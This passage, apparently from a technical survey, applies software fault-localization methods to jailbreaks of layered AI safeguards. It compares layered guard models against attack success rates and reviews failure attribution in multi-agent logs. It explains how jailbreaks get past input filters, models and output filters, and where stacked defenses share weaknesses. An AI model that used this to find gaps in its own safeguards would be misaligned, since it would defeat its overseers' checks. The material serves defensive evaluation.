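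A test can also help without splitting an ambiguity group. *Automatically Learning a Precise Measurement for Fault Diagnosis Capability of Test Cases* (2025) points out that a passing test that runs several of these groups lowers the suspiciousness of all the non-faulty parts in them.

Choosing better tests helps less with safeguards than with ordinary software. An attack that the input filter blocks separates that filter from the model, but outside testers may be unable to separate the model from the output filter. If the output filter scans refusals as well as answers, and the log counts every scan, the model and the output filter both ran on the same 40 attacks in the example. Both score 0.50 with Ochiai and 0.75 with Tarantula. No request can make the model run without the output filter, so no set of attacks can break the tie. The developer can break it by leaving scans of refusals out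 of the count or by adding a test mode that skips one of the two layers.

When a program has several faults, one can push another down the ranking. Callaghan and Fischer assume that the top-ranked part explains every failing test that ran it. They set those tests aside, rank the parts again using the remaining tests, and repeat until no failing tests are left. They tried this on 75,000 program versions with planted faults and 326 versions with up to 14 real faults. The method generally reduced the amount of fault-free code an engineer would inspect by 30 to 90 percent compared with the best existing formula, though results varied considerably between programs.

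In a strict safeguard stack, this procedure ends after one round. Every successful attack passed through all three layers, so setting aside the attacks that passed through the top-ranked layer leaves no failures to explain. Either of the other two layers would have explained the attacks equally well.

### Changing a part and rerunning the tests

In mutation-based fault localization, the engineer instead changes one part of the faulty program, reruns the tests and sees which results change. Each changed copy is a mutant, as it is when calculating a mutation score, but here the aim is to find an existing fault. If changing a line makes failing tests pass and has little effect on tests that already passed, the line is probably at or near the fault.

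Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, describe two well-known versions of the method, MUSE and Metallaxis. MUSE counts only changes between passing and failing. Suppose a mutant repairs r failing tests and breaks b passing ones, and that R and B are the totals of these counts over all mutants in the program. The mutant's score is:

MUSE = r − (R/B) × b

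Random changes to a program usually break many more tests than they repair, and the weight R/B adjusts for this. A line's score is the average over its mutants.

Metallaxis counts any change in a test's outcome, such as a different error message, even if the test still fails. It applies the Ochiai formula to these counts. If a mutant changes the outcome of c of the F failing tests and d of the passing tests, its score is:

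Metallaxis = c / √(F × (c + d))

A line's score is the highest score among its mutants.

A developer could apply both formulas to the safeguard stack by making one layer stricter at a time. The failing tests are the 10 successful attacks. The passing tests should include the 90 blocked attacks and legitimate requests that the system answers correctly. For Metallaxis, only changes between passing and failing count. The invented results below are for one change to each layer, with 100 legitimate requests.

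| Stricter layer | Successful attacks it now stops | Legitimate requests it now blocks | MUSE | Metallaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 4 | 12 | −5.75 | 0.32 |
| Model | 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 0.63 |
| Output filter | 3 | 1 | 2.19 | 0.47 |

The model ranks first with both formulas, although it is in the middle of the stack. A component's position doesn't determine its rank because the developer replays every request through the whole system after each change. The results also show which available repair would stop the most attacks for an acceptable loss of legitimate use.

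The legitimate requests are essential because without them, a developer could make any layer refuse everything, which would stop all 10 attacks and break no passing test. Every layer would then get a perfect Metallaxis score of 1.00. With 100 legitimate requests in the set, refusing everything would score only 0.30.

Switching a layer off can let blocked attacks through, but it doesn't stop attacks that already succeed, so every mutant made this way has a Metallaxis score of zero under pass/fail counting. To explain a particular jailbreak, a developer therefore has to strengthen layers rather than switch them off.

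A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next. If any change in wording counted as a change in outcome, as in the original Metallaxis, every mutant might appear to change the outcome of almost every test. The developer would probably have to run each request several times and count only changes between harmful and harmless results.

An outside tester can't use this method because it requires changing a layer and replaying the same attacks. The targeted attacks described earlier are a substitute in which the tester changes the requests instead of the layers. Even a developer may find some layers hard to change. Adjusting a filter's threshold is easy, but making the model stricter may require more training, which could change its behavior in ways unrelated to the attack.

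### Mutants that mislead the ranking

A change to sound code can make a failing test pass. For example, if a faulty line adds one too many to a total, a mutation elsewhere that subtracts one can cancel the error. The sound line then looks faulty.

In *FLIMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study these misleading mutants, which they define as mutants of correct code that change the outcome of at least one failing test. Their example has six statements, two of them faulty. Two correct statements tie for first place with scores of 1.00, while the faulty ones score 0.71 and 0.50. Setting the scores of all the misleading mutants to zero moves the two faulty statements up to first and second place.

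Liu and colleagues prove that a misleading mutant must lie on a path along which the error travels from the fault to the visible failure. In a large program, this rules out much of the code, because much of it isn't on any such path. In a strict safeguard stack, it rules out no layers, because a successful attack passes through all of them. Strengthening any layer might therefore stop the attack, even if that layer worked as designed.

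Whether such a result is misleading depends on what the developer wants to know. In the earlier Portuguese example, the output filter was the right layer to repair even though it had not broken its specification. A developer cannot use any formula to determine which layer broke its specification, because the replay results would be the same under any design.

Liu and colleagues used language models to recognize misleading mutants from the changed code and the test results, then lowered those mutants' scores. On 395 faulty program versions from *Defects4J*, their method ranked a faulty part first in 96 cases, while the methods they compared it with averaged 52. They trained the language models on examples in which the fault's location was known. To apply this approach to an AI system, a developer would need a collection of past jailbreaks for which the responsible layer was already known,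 but identifying that layer is what fault localization is supposed to do.

### Planted faults and real faults

To test a localization method, researchers need programs with faults in known locations. Planting the faults is the easiest way to get such programs, and most early comparisons of methods did this. Pearson and colleagues checked whether those comparisons' conclusions held for programmers' real mistakes.

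They took 310 real faults from *Defects4J*. For each one, they also made small changes to the repaired program on the lines that the repair had affected, creating 2,995 artificial faults in the same places. They ran seven localization methods on both sets, using the same tests. Their main measure was the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements in the program, so lower is better. These are the averages for four of the methods.

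| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Ochiai | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Tarantula | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| MUSE | 7.8% | 20.6% |

Metallaxis was the best of the seven methods on artificial faults and the second worst on real ones. Pearson and colleagues also retested ten claims from earlier research that one method was better than another. Seven of the ten held up on artificial faults, though the differences were small. None held up on real faults, where four of the comparisons were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference.

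The artificial faults gave the mutation-based methods an unfair advantage. If a mutation has turned a plus sign into a minus sign, another mutation can turn it back and repair every failing test at once. A single mutation could undo almost none of the real faults, which hurt MUSE in particular because it counts only changes between passing and failing. Pearson and colleagues found that the definition of a changed outcome had a large effect on mutation-based methods, while the choice of formula mattered little. This is a problem for a developer working with safeguards, who may have to use the pass/fail definition because the wording of answers varies.

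Researchers can test a method for diagnosing safeguards by switching off a filter to create a known fault. A method that tries one change at a time would do very well on this test, because switching the filter back on exactly reverses the fault. A real weakness, such as a model that accepts certain fictional pretexts in certain languages, may have no such simple repair. Success on disabled filters would therefore be weak evidence that the method could find the cause of a real jailbreak.

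The mutation-based methods also had trouble with statements they couldn't change, often because a change would have stopped the program from compiling. About 10 percent of the real faults involved such a statement. The methods ranked these statements last, which pulled down Metallaxis's average score, although in a typical case it did slightly better than the other methods. A company that buys its model from another developer has the same problem, because it can adjust its own filters but not the model's refusal training.

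Pearson and colleagues tried filling such gaps with spectrum-based scores. They also tried averaging the two kinds of score for every statement, which worked best overall. On 395 real faults, averaging placed a faulty statement in the top five for 36 percent of faults and in the top ten for 45 percent, compared with 30 and 39 percent for DStar, the best spectrum-based method. Averaging is poorly suited to a safeguard stack, because the spectrum-based scores would bring back the bias toward the last layer.

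Real faults are often missing code. In about 30 percent of cases, the programmer's repair only adds code, so the faulty program has no wrong line to find. Pearson and colleagues therefore counted any place where the missing code could go as a correct answer. Safeguard stacks can have similar gaps, such as the rule that let some responses skip the output filter in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's system. A ranking of the layers alone would miss such a rule, so a developer should list it as a separate part.

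The success rates in software don't show how well the methods would work on safeguards. Placing a faulty statement in the top five is useful in a program with thousands of statements, but a top five would include every layer in a stack of three. Even a random guess would put the right layer first a third of the time. Mutation-based methods also take a lot of computation on large programs. Pearson and colleagues needed more than 100,000 hours of processor time to score all their faults, whereas a stack with three layers and a few changes to each would need only a handful of replays of the attack set.

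### Working without a coverage record

Engineers sometimes have to find a fault without a record of which code ran. Saboor Yaraghi, Gharachorlu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models*, reconstruct that record from the log of a single failed test. They look for faults in the test script, whose source code they can read, and the black box is the product under test. Their problem therefore differs from the jailbreak tester's, despite the similar-sounding title.

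The script contains commands that write messages to the log. A program compares the fixed wording in each message with these commands. If only one command matches, it must have run, but if several match, the program can't determine which one produced the message. It then estimates whether the rest of the code ran by tracing the possible routes through each function and keeping those that include all the commands known to have run and none of those known not to have run. Finally, it removes functions that have no caller in the estimated record of what ran. A language model reads the remaining code and the error message and ranks the likely faults.

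Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues tried the method on faulty Python test scripts from an industrial partner. The best estimates of which code ran had an F1 score of about 90 percent, which combines the share of the estimate that is correct with the share of the true record it recovers. When the language model was allowed to name three blocks of code, at least one was faulty in 81 percent of cases.

But the language model was just as accurate when it read the entire script, so the accuracy did not come from the reconstructed record. Removing the code that probably hadn't run cut the model's processing time by up to 34 percent. The method worked because the model could read the source code and find inconsistencies in it, such as a device type that appeared in one list but was missing from a similar one.

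Other recent methods also depend on reading the code. Yeo, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Improving LLM-Based Fault Localization with External Memory and Project Context*, gave a language model summaries of each project and advice drawn from earlier debugging attempts. On 350 *Defects4J* bugs, the method located 12.7 percent more faulty methods than earlier tools based on language models, in about 17 seconds per bug. Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues, whose own scripts were private, warn that language models may have seen public bug collections during training, which could inflate these results and those of Liu and colleagues.

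A developer could give a language model the filter rules, the hidden instructions and the log of a jailbreak, and ask it to find the gap. An outside tester has none of these, but does have the attack scripts and the judge, and the method of Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues might find mistakes there. Such mistakes are common in software testing. In one study they cite, of five electronic control units in cars, 27 to 53 percent of test failures came from errors in the tests or their specifications.

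The step that matches messages to commands could also match refusals to layers if each layer had its own wording. It would fail on systems that use one message for several layers, as NVIDIA's toolkit does by default. With distinct messages, a tester could work out how far each blocked attack got and fill in the missing counts. Even with those counts, the Tarantula and Ochiai formulas would always rank the output filter first in a strict stack.

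## Experiments on finding the faulty step in logged AI agents

Researchers have also tried to locate faults in multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents take turns working on a task. One agent may plan, another search the web and a third write code. When the system gives a wrong answer, its developer has a log of the steps and wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. A jailbreak tester sees only the final answer, so poor results even with a log would be discouraging.

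### Asking a model to read the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. A program designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

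Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first labels, which they then discussed until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole log and named the agent and step it judged to be at fault. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In binary search, it chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

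On average, the all-at-once method found the right agent 53.5 percent of the time, the highest score of any method, but it found the right step only 8.7 percent of the time, less than the 11.6 percent expected from random guessing. The step-by-step method had the highest score for steps, 14.2 percent, but found the right agent only 32 percent of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

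The methods did better at finding overall patterns. Across the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer might likewise be able to find which safeguard fails most often across an attack set, even if the verdicts on single attacks are unreliable. But this works only if the wrong verdicts don't all point to the same layer, as they do when Ochiai or Tarantula scores a strict stack.

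### Rerunning the failed task

In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied spectrum-based fault localization to the Who&When failures. Agents given the same task twice may take different steps, and may succeed one time and fail the next. Their method, FAMAS, uses this variation by rerunning each failed task 20 times and treating the runs as tests. A language model then turns each log into a list of who acted, what they did and what resulted, and merges entries that mean the same thing.

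The score starts from an existing formula called Kulczynski2. If F runs failed, and an action occurred in f of the failed runs and g of the successful ones, then:

K = ½ × (f/F + f/(f + g))

Suppose that 14 of 21 runs failed, and that a badly worded web search occurred in 12 of the failed runs and one successful run. Its score is 0.89. A planning step that occurred in every run scores 0.83, so the search ranks higher. FAMAS then adjusts the score for the habits of the agents:

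S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

Here α grows with the number of times the action occurred in the original failed run. β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurred. FAMAS also changes K so that a run in which the action was repeated counts as less than one run (0.9 for two occurrences, 0.81 for three).

FAMAS ranked the right agent first in 57.6 percent of cases and the right action first in 29.4 percent. FAMAS requires a record of which reruns succeeded, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o when it was given the correct answer to the task. In that setting, GPT-4o's best scores were 54.6 percent for the agent and 19.7 percent for the step.

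The improvement on actions is partly due to an easier task, because FAMAS treats a search at step 3 and a similar search at step 21 as one action, while GPT-4o had to name the exact step. Ge and colleagues also compared settings on the same 184 logs and used one of the best, so FAMAS might do less well on new failures.

The researchers found the faulty action in 21.7 percent of cases when they replaced their own formula with Ochiai, and in only 2.2 percent with Tarantula. Tarantula uses the share of successful runs that contain an action, which can't be calculated if every run fails. Rerunning was slow, with FAMAS taking an average of 105 minutes per failure. Using 5 reruns instead of 20 lowered the number of correctly identified actions from 54 to about 46.

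Reruns can help FAMAS find the faulty step because agents take different routes to an answer. But in a strict safeguard stack, every successful attack takes the same route, so Kulczynski2 would rank the output filter first, as Ochiai and Tarantula do.

### Changing the input

A safeguard stack has a more fixed structure than a team of agents. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) studies systems more like such a stack, in which several neural networks are connected in a fixed arrangement. The method runs the system on an input and on an altered copy, and logs each module's inputs and outputs. The tester specifies in advance how the outputs of the two runs should be related. For example, adding fog to a photograph should not make an object detector report new objects.

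SETA counts a system failure whenever any module breaks one of its relations. A module's failure contribution is the share of these failures in which that module broke a relation. SETA divides each contribution by their sum to give each module a share of the blame. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output of any module, but a harmless change inside the system can count as a failure even if the final output is fine.

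Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a railway vision system with an object detector and five classifiers, two of which ran during the test. SETA gave the detector the highest score for every kind of image damage they reported. With fog, the detector scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The published scores can't be shares of blame, because they add up to 0.25 for one kind of damage and 1.05 for another. The researchers had no labels showing which module was at fault, and they didn't compare SETA with any other attribution method.

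Three image classifiers with known accuracy allowed a more direct check of the results. SETA's estimates were within two percentage points of the true values, but it picked the wrong classifier as the weakest. The one it picked was 80.0 percent accurate, while another was 79.8 percent accurate. This small error shows that good estimates can still give the wrong ranking when modules are similarly accurate.

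A developer could use SETA on safeguards by requiring that rewording a harmful request not change a filter's verdict. Suppose the input filter blocks a plain request, but a disguised version gets past the input filter, the model and the output filter. The input filter has violated the requirement. But SETA also counts a fault against any module that runs on only one version of the input, so the model and output filter, which ran only on the disguised version, would each get at least as much blame as the input filter.

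### Faults put in on purpose

Expert labels are slow to produce and may be wrong. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built Who&When, generated labels automatically. They took a successful run, corrupted one step and let the agents continue from there. If the task then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the decisive error.

They also labelled runs that had failed without interference. A language model that knew the correct answer proposed a better action for the first step, and the agents continued from there. If the task still failed, the model tried the second step, and so on until a correction led to success. The researchers produced more than 2,000 labelled runs with these two procedures and used the runs to train a small model to find decisive errors.

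The published procedure reruns the agents once per change. Since the same agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed, some of the resulting fault labels may be due to luck. Repeating each run with and without the change would show how often this happens. A developer who replays a jailbreak after changing one layer needs the same check.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) tested methods on 1,228 failed runs with both natural and injected failures, including all of Who&When and a newer collection of injected failures, Who&When Pro. Their own method, also called BLADE, uses Jev, the decision model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used in their filters. Jev identifies which earlier steps each step relied on and judges whether the agent used that information correctly. It then reads the whole log alongside these findings and picks the decisive error.

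On Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step for 80.9 percent of the injected faults but only 31.0 percent of the natural ones. The difference is partly due to the length of the logs. The natural logs average about 50 steps, and BLADE's accuracy on the injected faults fell to 56.1 percent when the agents took more than seven steps.

Injected faults can also leave clues that real faults don't. In 636 of the 811 injected Magentic-One runs, the altered step was the only one that didn't match the system's own progress record. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing. Even so, 59.5 percent of the decisions that BLADE flagged as misusing their source were the decisive error in these runs, compared with 11.9 percent in Who&When. Pearson and colleagues had found a similar problem in ordinary programs, where some methods did much better on artificial faults than on real ones.

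### Comparing results on the same logs

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a method called AgentLocate in *Who Broke the System?*. A language model proposes the faulty agent and step, then three reviewers check the proposal and vote, with more confident votes counting for more. The researchers then train the proposing model on the reviews. They tested the method on a part of Who&When held out from training. Judging from the published percentages, this part had 42 short logs and 24 from Magentic-One, so a single log changes the score by 2.4 or 4.2 percentage points, respectively.

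The table compares results on Who&When. None of the models that read the logs had the correct answer to the task.

| Study | Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, all at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
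| Ge and colleagues | FAMAS, 20 reruns | 56% | 24% | 62% | 41% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | AgenTracer | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| Xia and colleagues | AgentLocate, all at once | 69% | 38% | 63% | 17% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev, all at once | 64% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues | BLADE | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |

Only some of these numbers are directly comparable, because the FAMAS step scores are based on merged actions and the AgentLocate scores come from a subset of the logs. When AgentLocate processed the Magentic-One logs step by step, its step score rose from 17 to 38 percent, a difference of only five logs.

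The model reading the log seems to matter more than the method. When Jev replaced GPT-4o, the share of faulty steps found by the all-at-once method rose from 14 to 50 percent on the short logs and from 4 to 24 percent on Magentic-One, although the form of the question also changed. The extra checks in BLADE added 4 points on the short logs and 7 on Magentic-One. AgenTracer also did much worse when Xia and colleagues tried it with an older base model, finding the right step in 12 percent of their short logs and in none of the 24 Magentic-One logs.

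Every method in the table found the faulty step in fewer than half of the Magentic-One failures. Xia and colleagues noticed that methods often blamed agents that check or retrieve information late in a task, where earlier mistakes first become visible. These agents were also among the most common true causes, so blaming them was often correct. In a safeguard stack, a method with a similar bias would tend to blame the output filter, because it is the last layer to handle a harmful answer.

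### One decisive error or several

Who&When attributes each failure to the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In a strict safeguard stack, a block at any layer would have stopped the attack, so the earliest such step is always the input filter. A developer who used this rule would blame the input filter for every jailbreak, and one who used Ochiai or Tarantula would always blame the output filter.

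Blaming early steps makes more sense for ordinary tasks, because a bad search result can mislead every agent that relies on it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, therefore score steps near the start as more suspicious. But an input filter that passes a harmful request doesn't mislead the output filter, which can still check the response independently.

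*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption of a single cause and defines the task as finding a set of plausible faulty steps, with a reason for each. This approach suits jailbreaks better. In the Portuguese example, the set could include the model, because it broke its specification, and the output filter, because extending it would have stopped the attack. A list of layers without reasons would be little use, since all three layers let the attack through.

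Unlike jailbreaks, task failures are also usually accidental. Xia and colleagues tried two methods for tracing poisoned documents, and both found the responsible agent less than 34 percent of the time on the short logs. They argue that deliberate tampering leaves traces that ordinary mistakes don't. But a jailbreak tester already knows where the attack entered, and those traces wouldn't show which safeguard should have caught it.

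### Rerunning without a log

Incomplete logs make diagnosis harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compares logs of only the agents' outputs with logs that also include their inputs. The fuller logs improved accuracy by up to 76 percent. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) similarly keeps the run and its label the same and changes only the evidence shown. A developer could use this method on safeguards to measure how much accuracy a tester loses by seeing only the final answer.

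*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes making the text traceable as the agents generate it, so that an investigator can later tell which agent contributed what. A developer would have to add this in advance, so it doesn't help someone testing an existing product.

Rerunning needs the least access of all these techniques, because anyone can send the same jailbreak 20 times. But FAMAS compares what happened inside successful and failed runs, and an outsider sees only the outcomes. If the jailbreak succeeds 8 times out of 20, the tester can estimate that prompt's success rate but can't tell how much each layer contributed to it.

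If the input filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, one success among the reruns shows that the filter passes that prompt, so the 12 failures must have happened later in the stack. The prompt can then serve as an anchor of the kind described earlier.

The same reasoning can narrow the estimate of the filter's pass rate. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts succeed on the first try, and 35 succeed at least once in 20 tries. The filter must pass at least 35 of the prompts, up from the minimum of 10 established by the first try. Either the filter or a later layer may have blocked each of the other 65.

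This inference fails if the filter's verdicts vary, if the provider changes the filter between runs, or if the filter takes the user's earlier requests into account. A judge that wrongly flags a safe answer as harmful would also create a false anchor. Rerunning can't separate the model's effect from the output filter's, because the model may write a different response each time for the filter to check.

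## Experiments on safeguard stacks whose parts are known

Unlike outside testers, the people who build a safeguard stack can log what each layer does, or remove a layer and resend the same prompts. Several research groups did this in 2026, and their results show how much real safeguards mask and duplicate each other.

### What an input filter hides

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment with the Jev filters is the simplest of these. They stored one reply from a small language model to each prompt, then worked out what would have happened to that reply with no filter, with an input filter alone, and with filters on both the input and the output. Every version uses the same replies, so chance differences between runs can't affect the comparison. These are the results for the 720 prompts labelled unsafe.

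| Outcome | No filter | Input filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked on the way in | – | 698 | 661 |
| Refused by the model | 193 | 5 | 12 |
| Blocked on the way out | – | – | 7 |
| Answered | 527 | 17 | 40 |

The input filter alone also masks most of the model's refusals. With the filter on, the model's refusals dropped from 193 to 5. This means that 188 of the filter's 698 blocks were on prompts the model would have refused anyway, and the filter changed the outcome for the other 510.

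The two runs together show what each layer would do with every prompt.

| | Model would answer | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Filter passes | 17 | 5 |
| Filter blocks | 510 | 188 |

If the two layers were independent, about 16 prompts would get past both, and 17 did. This only weakly supports the product formula, because 22 prompts got past the filter, and with so few, a moderate correlation between the layers could easily go unnoticed.

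The filter blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts, none of which the model refused on its own. The model refused 3 others, the same number as without the filter. Masking therefore exaggerated the filter's benefit but not its harm to legitimate users.

These prompts were plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. A well-disguised request might get past both the filter and the model, so the overlap could be quite different for jailbreaks.

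### Combining two guards

Luo and Han did use jailbreaks in their study, CASCADE, which covers 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They tested five of the attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured how much various defenses, alone and in combination, reduced the attack success rate.

Several of the defenses are guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as harmful or safe. As output filters, Llama Guard cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 67.0 percent and WildGuard by 70.8 percent. If they were independent, using both would leave 0.330 × 0.292, or 9.6 percent, of the original ASR, a cut of 90.4 percent. The measured cut with both was 83.7 percent.

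The same calculation is possible for every pair of filters that Luo and Han tested against the attacks. The perplexity filter blocks improbable text, and the others are trained classifiers or guard models.

| Pair | Where | Each alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Prompt Guard | Input | 19.2%, 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| Perplexity filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Input | 19.2%, 70.1% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
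| Prompt Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Input | 54.0%, 70.1% | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Prompt Guard, WildGuard | Input | 54.0%, 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard | Output | 67.0%, 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| WildGuard, GuardReasoner | Output | 70.8%, 67.2% | 90.4% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard, XGuard | Output | 70.8%, 15.8% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Llama Guard, XGuard | Output | 67.0%, 15.8% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

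All six pairs without the perplexity filter do worse than predicted, and both pairs with it do slightly better. One would expect this if similar safeguards missed the same attacks, but the percentages are too rough to establish that they do.

Each figure is an average over five attacks, and multiplying two guards' averages doesn't generally give the average for the guards together, even if they are independent within each attack. Suppose there were only two attacks, and Llama Guard left 60 percent of the ASR for one and 6 percent for the other, while WildGuard left 55 and 3 percent. The averages, 33 and 29 percent, match the published ones. If the guards were independent within each attack, together they would leave 33 percent for the first and 0.2 percent for the second, an average cut of 83.4 percent, which is almost exactly what Luo and Han measured. The whole shortfall could therefore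 come from some attacks being harder to catch than others.

The ASR also counts a goal as reached if any of up to 80 tries succeeds, which distorts the comparison in the other direction. Suppose an attack always works on an unguarded model, each guard lets through a tenth of the tries, and the attacker has 15 tries per goal. With either guard alone, the attacker reaches 79 percent of the goals. The product formula predicts 63 percent with both. But two independent guards would let through only one try in a hundred, so the attacker would reach 14 percent of the goals.

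The averages can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the safeguards. Testing this properly would require the result of every attempt under each safeguard.

### The same attack, run twice

Alotaibi and Ahmed kept results for each harmful goal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna:

- a guard model
- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual strings of characters
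- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a step that alters several copies of the prompt, compares the replies and returns one from the majority, whether refusals or answers

The researchers then ran an automated search for fluent jailbreaks targeting 100 harmful goals. They attacked each safeguard separately and repeated the whole process three times.

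To test whether two safeguards fail on the same goals, they measured the correlation φ, which is called ρ in the earlier formula for two layers. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On its own, this looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

But the researchers also attacked the model three times with no safeguards. The goals reached in these runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620, with a range of 0.564 to 0.658. This agreement must come from the goals, the model, the attack and the judge, since no safeguard was present. Only five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, and the highest exceeded it by 0.026, which is less than the variation among the three undefended comparisons.

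The safeguards tended to fail on the same goals, mostly because some goals were easier for the attack to reach even on the undefended model. After the researchers adjusted for how often the attack reached each goal on that model, the average φ for the 15 pairs of safeguards fell 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. The results are not evidence that any particular pairing of safeguards was to blame.

This is less surprising given how the study defines a failure. An attack on the text filter or on a probe succeeds only if that safeguard passes the prompt and Vicuna writes something harmful. Each test therefore involves two layers, the safeguard and Vicuna itself.

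#### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

These searches had produced different prompts for each safeguard, but in a deployed stack every safeguard receives the same request. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore collected 800 prompts from all the searches and tested each prompt on every safeguard.

The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own replies. They therefore now had a φ of 1.000 with each other and with the undefended model, although that value would normally mean that two safeguards shared every weakness. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts.

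A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Its φ with the undefended model was 0.965, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The Jev filter's 188 redundant blocks are a milder case. In both studies, only a run without the safeguard showed how many of its blocks stopped prompts that would otherwise have succeeded.

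#### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked complete stacks. The guard model stopped nearly everything by itself, so the test without it was more informative. In that test, the attack got past the other six safeguards in 57.3 percent of attempts. The best of the six, used alone, let through 64.7 percent, so the other five added only modest protection.

The researchers had tried to predict this result by counting the goals on which each of the six safeguards failed when tested alone, which gave 47.3 percent. They attribute the difference to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack could produce a similar gap without any interaction. Each run against the undefended model reached about 74 percent of the goals, and two runs correlated at 0.62. By the formula for two layers, two runs would both succeed on only 67 percent of the goals, so the method would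 underestimate the ASR by seven points even with no safeguards. For the four pairs of safeguards the researchers tested this way, the gaps were seven to nine points.

With six separate runs, the share of goals reached every time would be even lower. The experiment is good evidence that separate tests can make a stack look safer than it is, but it isn't good evidence that the safeguards weakened each other.

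The guard model's failure rate also depended on the attack. It let through 3 percent of attempts by the main search but 19 percent when another language model rewrote the requests, although the second attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts. Overlap is hard to measure for a safeguard that almost never fails. The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were all between 0.01 and 0.11, largely because it had so few failures to compare.

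#### An earlier version with a different answer

These results revise an earlier version of the study. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 for the same 15 pairings and rejected independence for all of them. They had attacked each safeguard only once and had no undefended runs to compare with each other. The searches also shared a sequence of random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could face identical searches and appear to fail together.

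Even in that version, the researchers decided they couldn't blame similar mechanisms for the shared failures. Among goals of similar difficulty, only the two probes still clearly failed together. When the researchers graded the replies again, three pairs clearly failed together. When they reset the filters' thresholds using outside prompts, the only such pair was a probe and the filter for improbable text, which work in quite different ways.

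The result for the six-safeguard stack changed even more. In the earlier version, the attack reached none of the 100 goals, although the separate tests had predicted 19. The later version set its thresholds on outside prompts, and its searches started with prompts that already worked on the undefended model. Either change might explain why the same kinds of safeguards went from stopping every attempt to stopping fewer than half.

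### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, cites an earlier version of the seven-safeguard study and applies the same correlation to a different kind of stack, whose safeguards check actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. One layer consists of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The other four are language models that judge whether the action is dangerous. Yang gave all five layers 1,119 actions, of which 560 were labeled as actions that should be blocked.

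The rules missed 13.4 percent of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. Together they missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent missed 5.2 percent together, compared with the 1.1 percent expected under independence.

To make such results easier to compare, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

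n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Two independent layers give n = 2. The two judges give n = 1.3, so the second judge adds much less protection than an independent layer would. The rules and a judge give n = 2.1.

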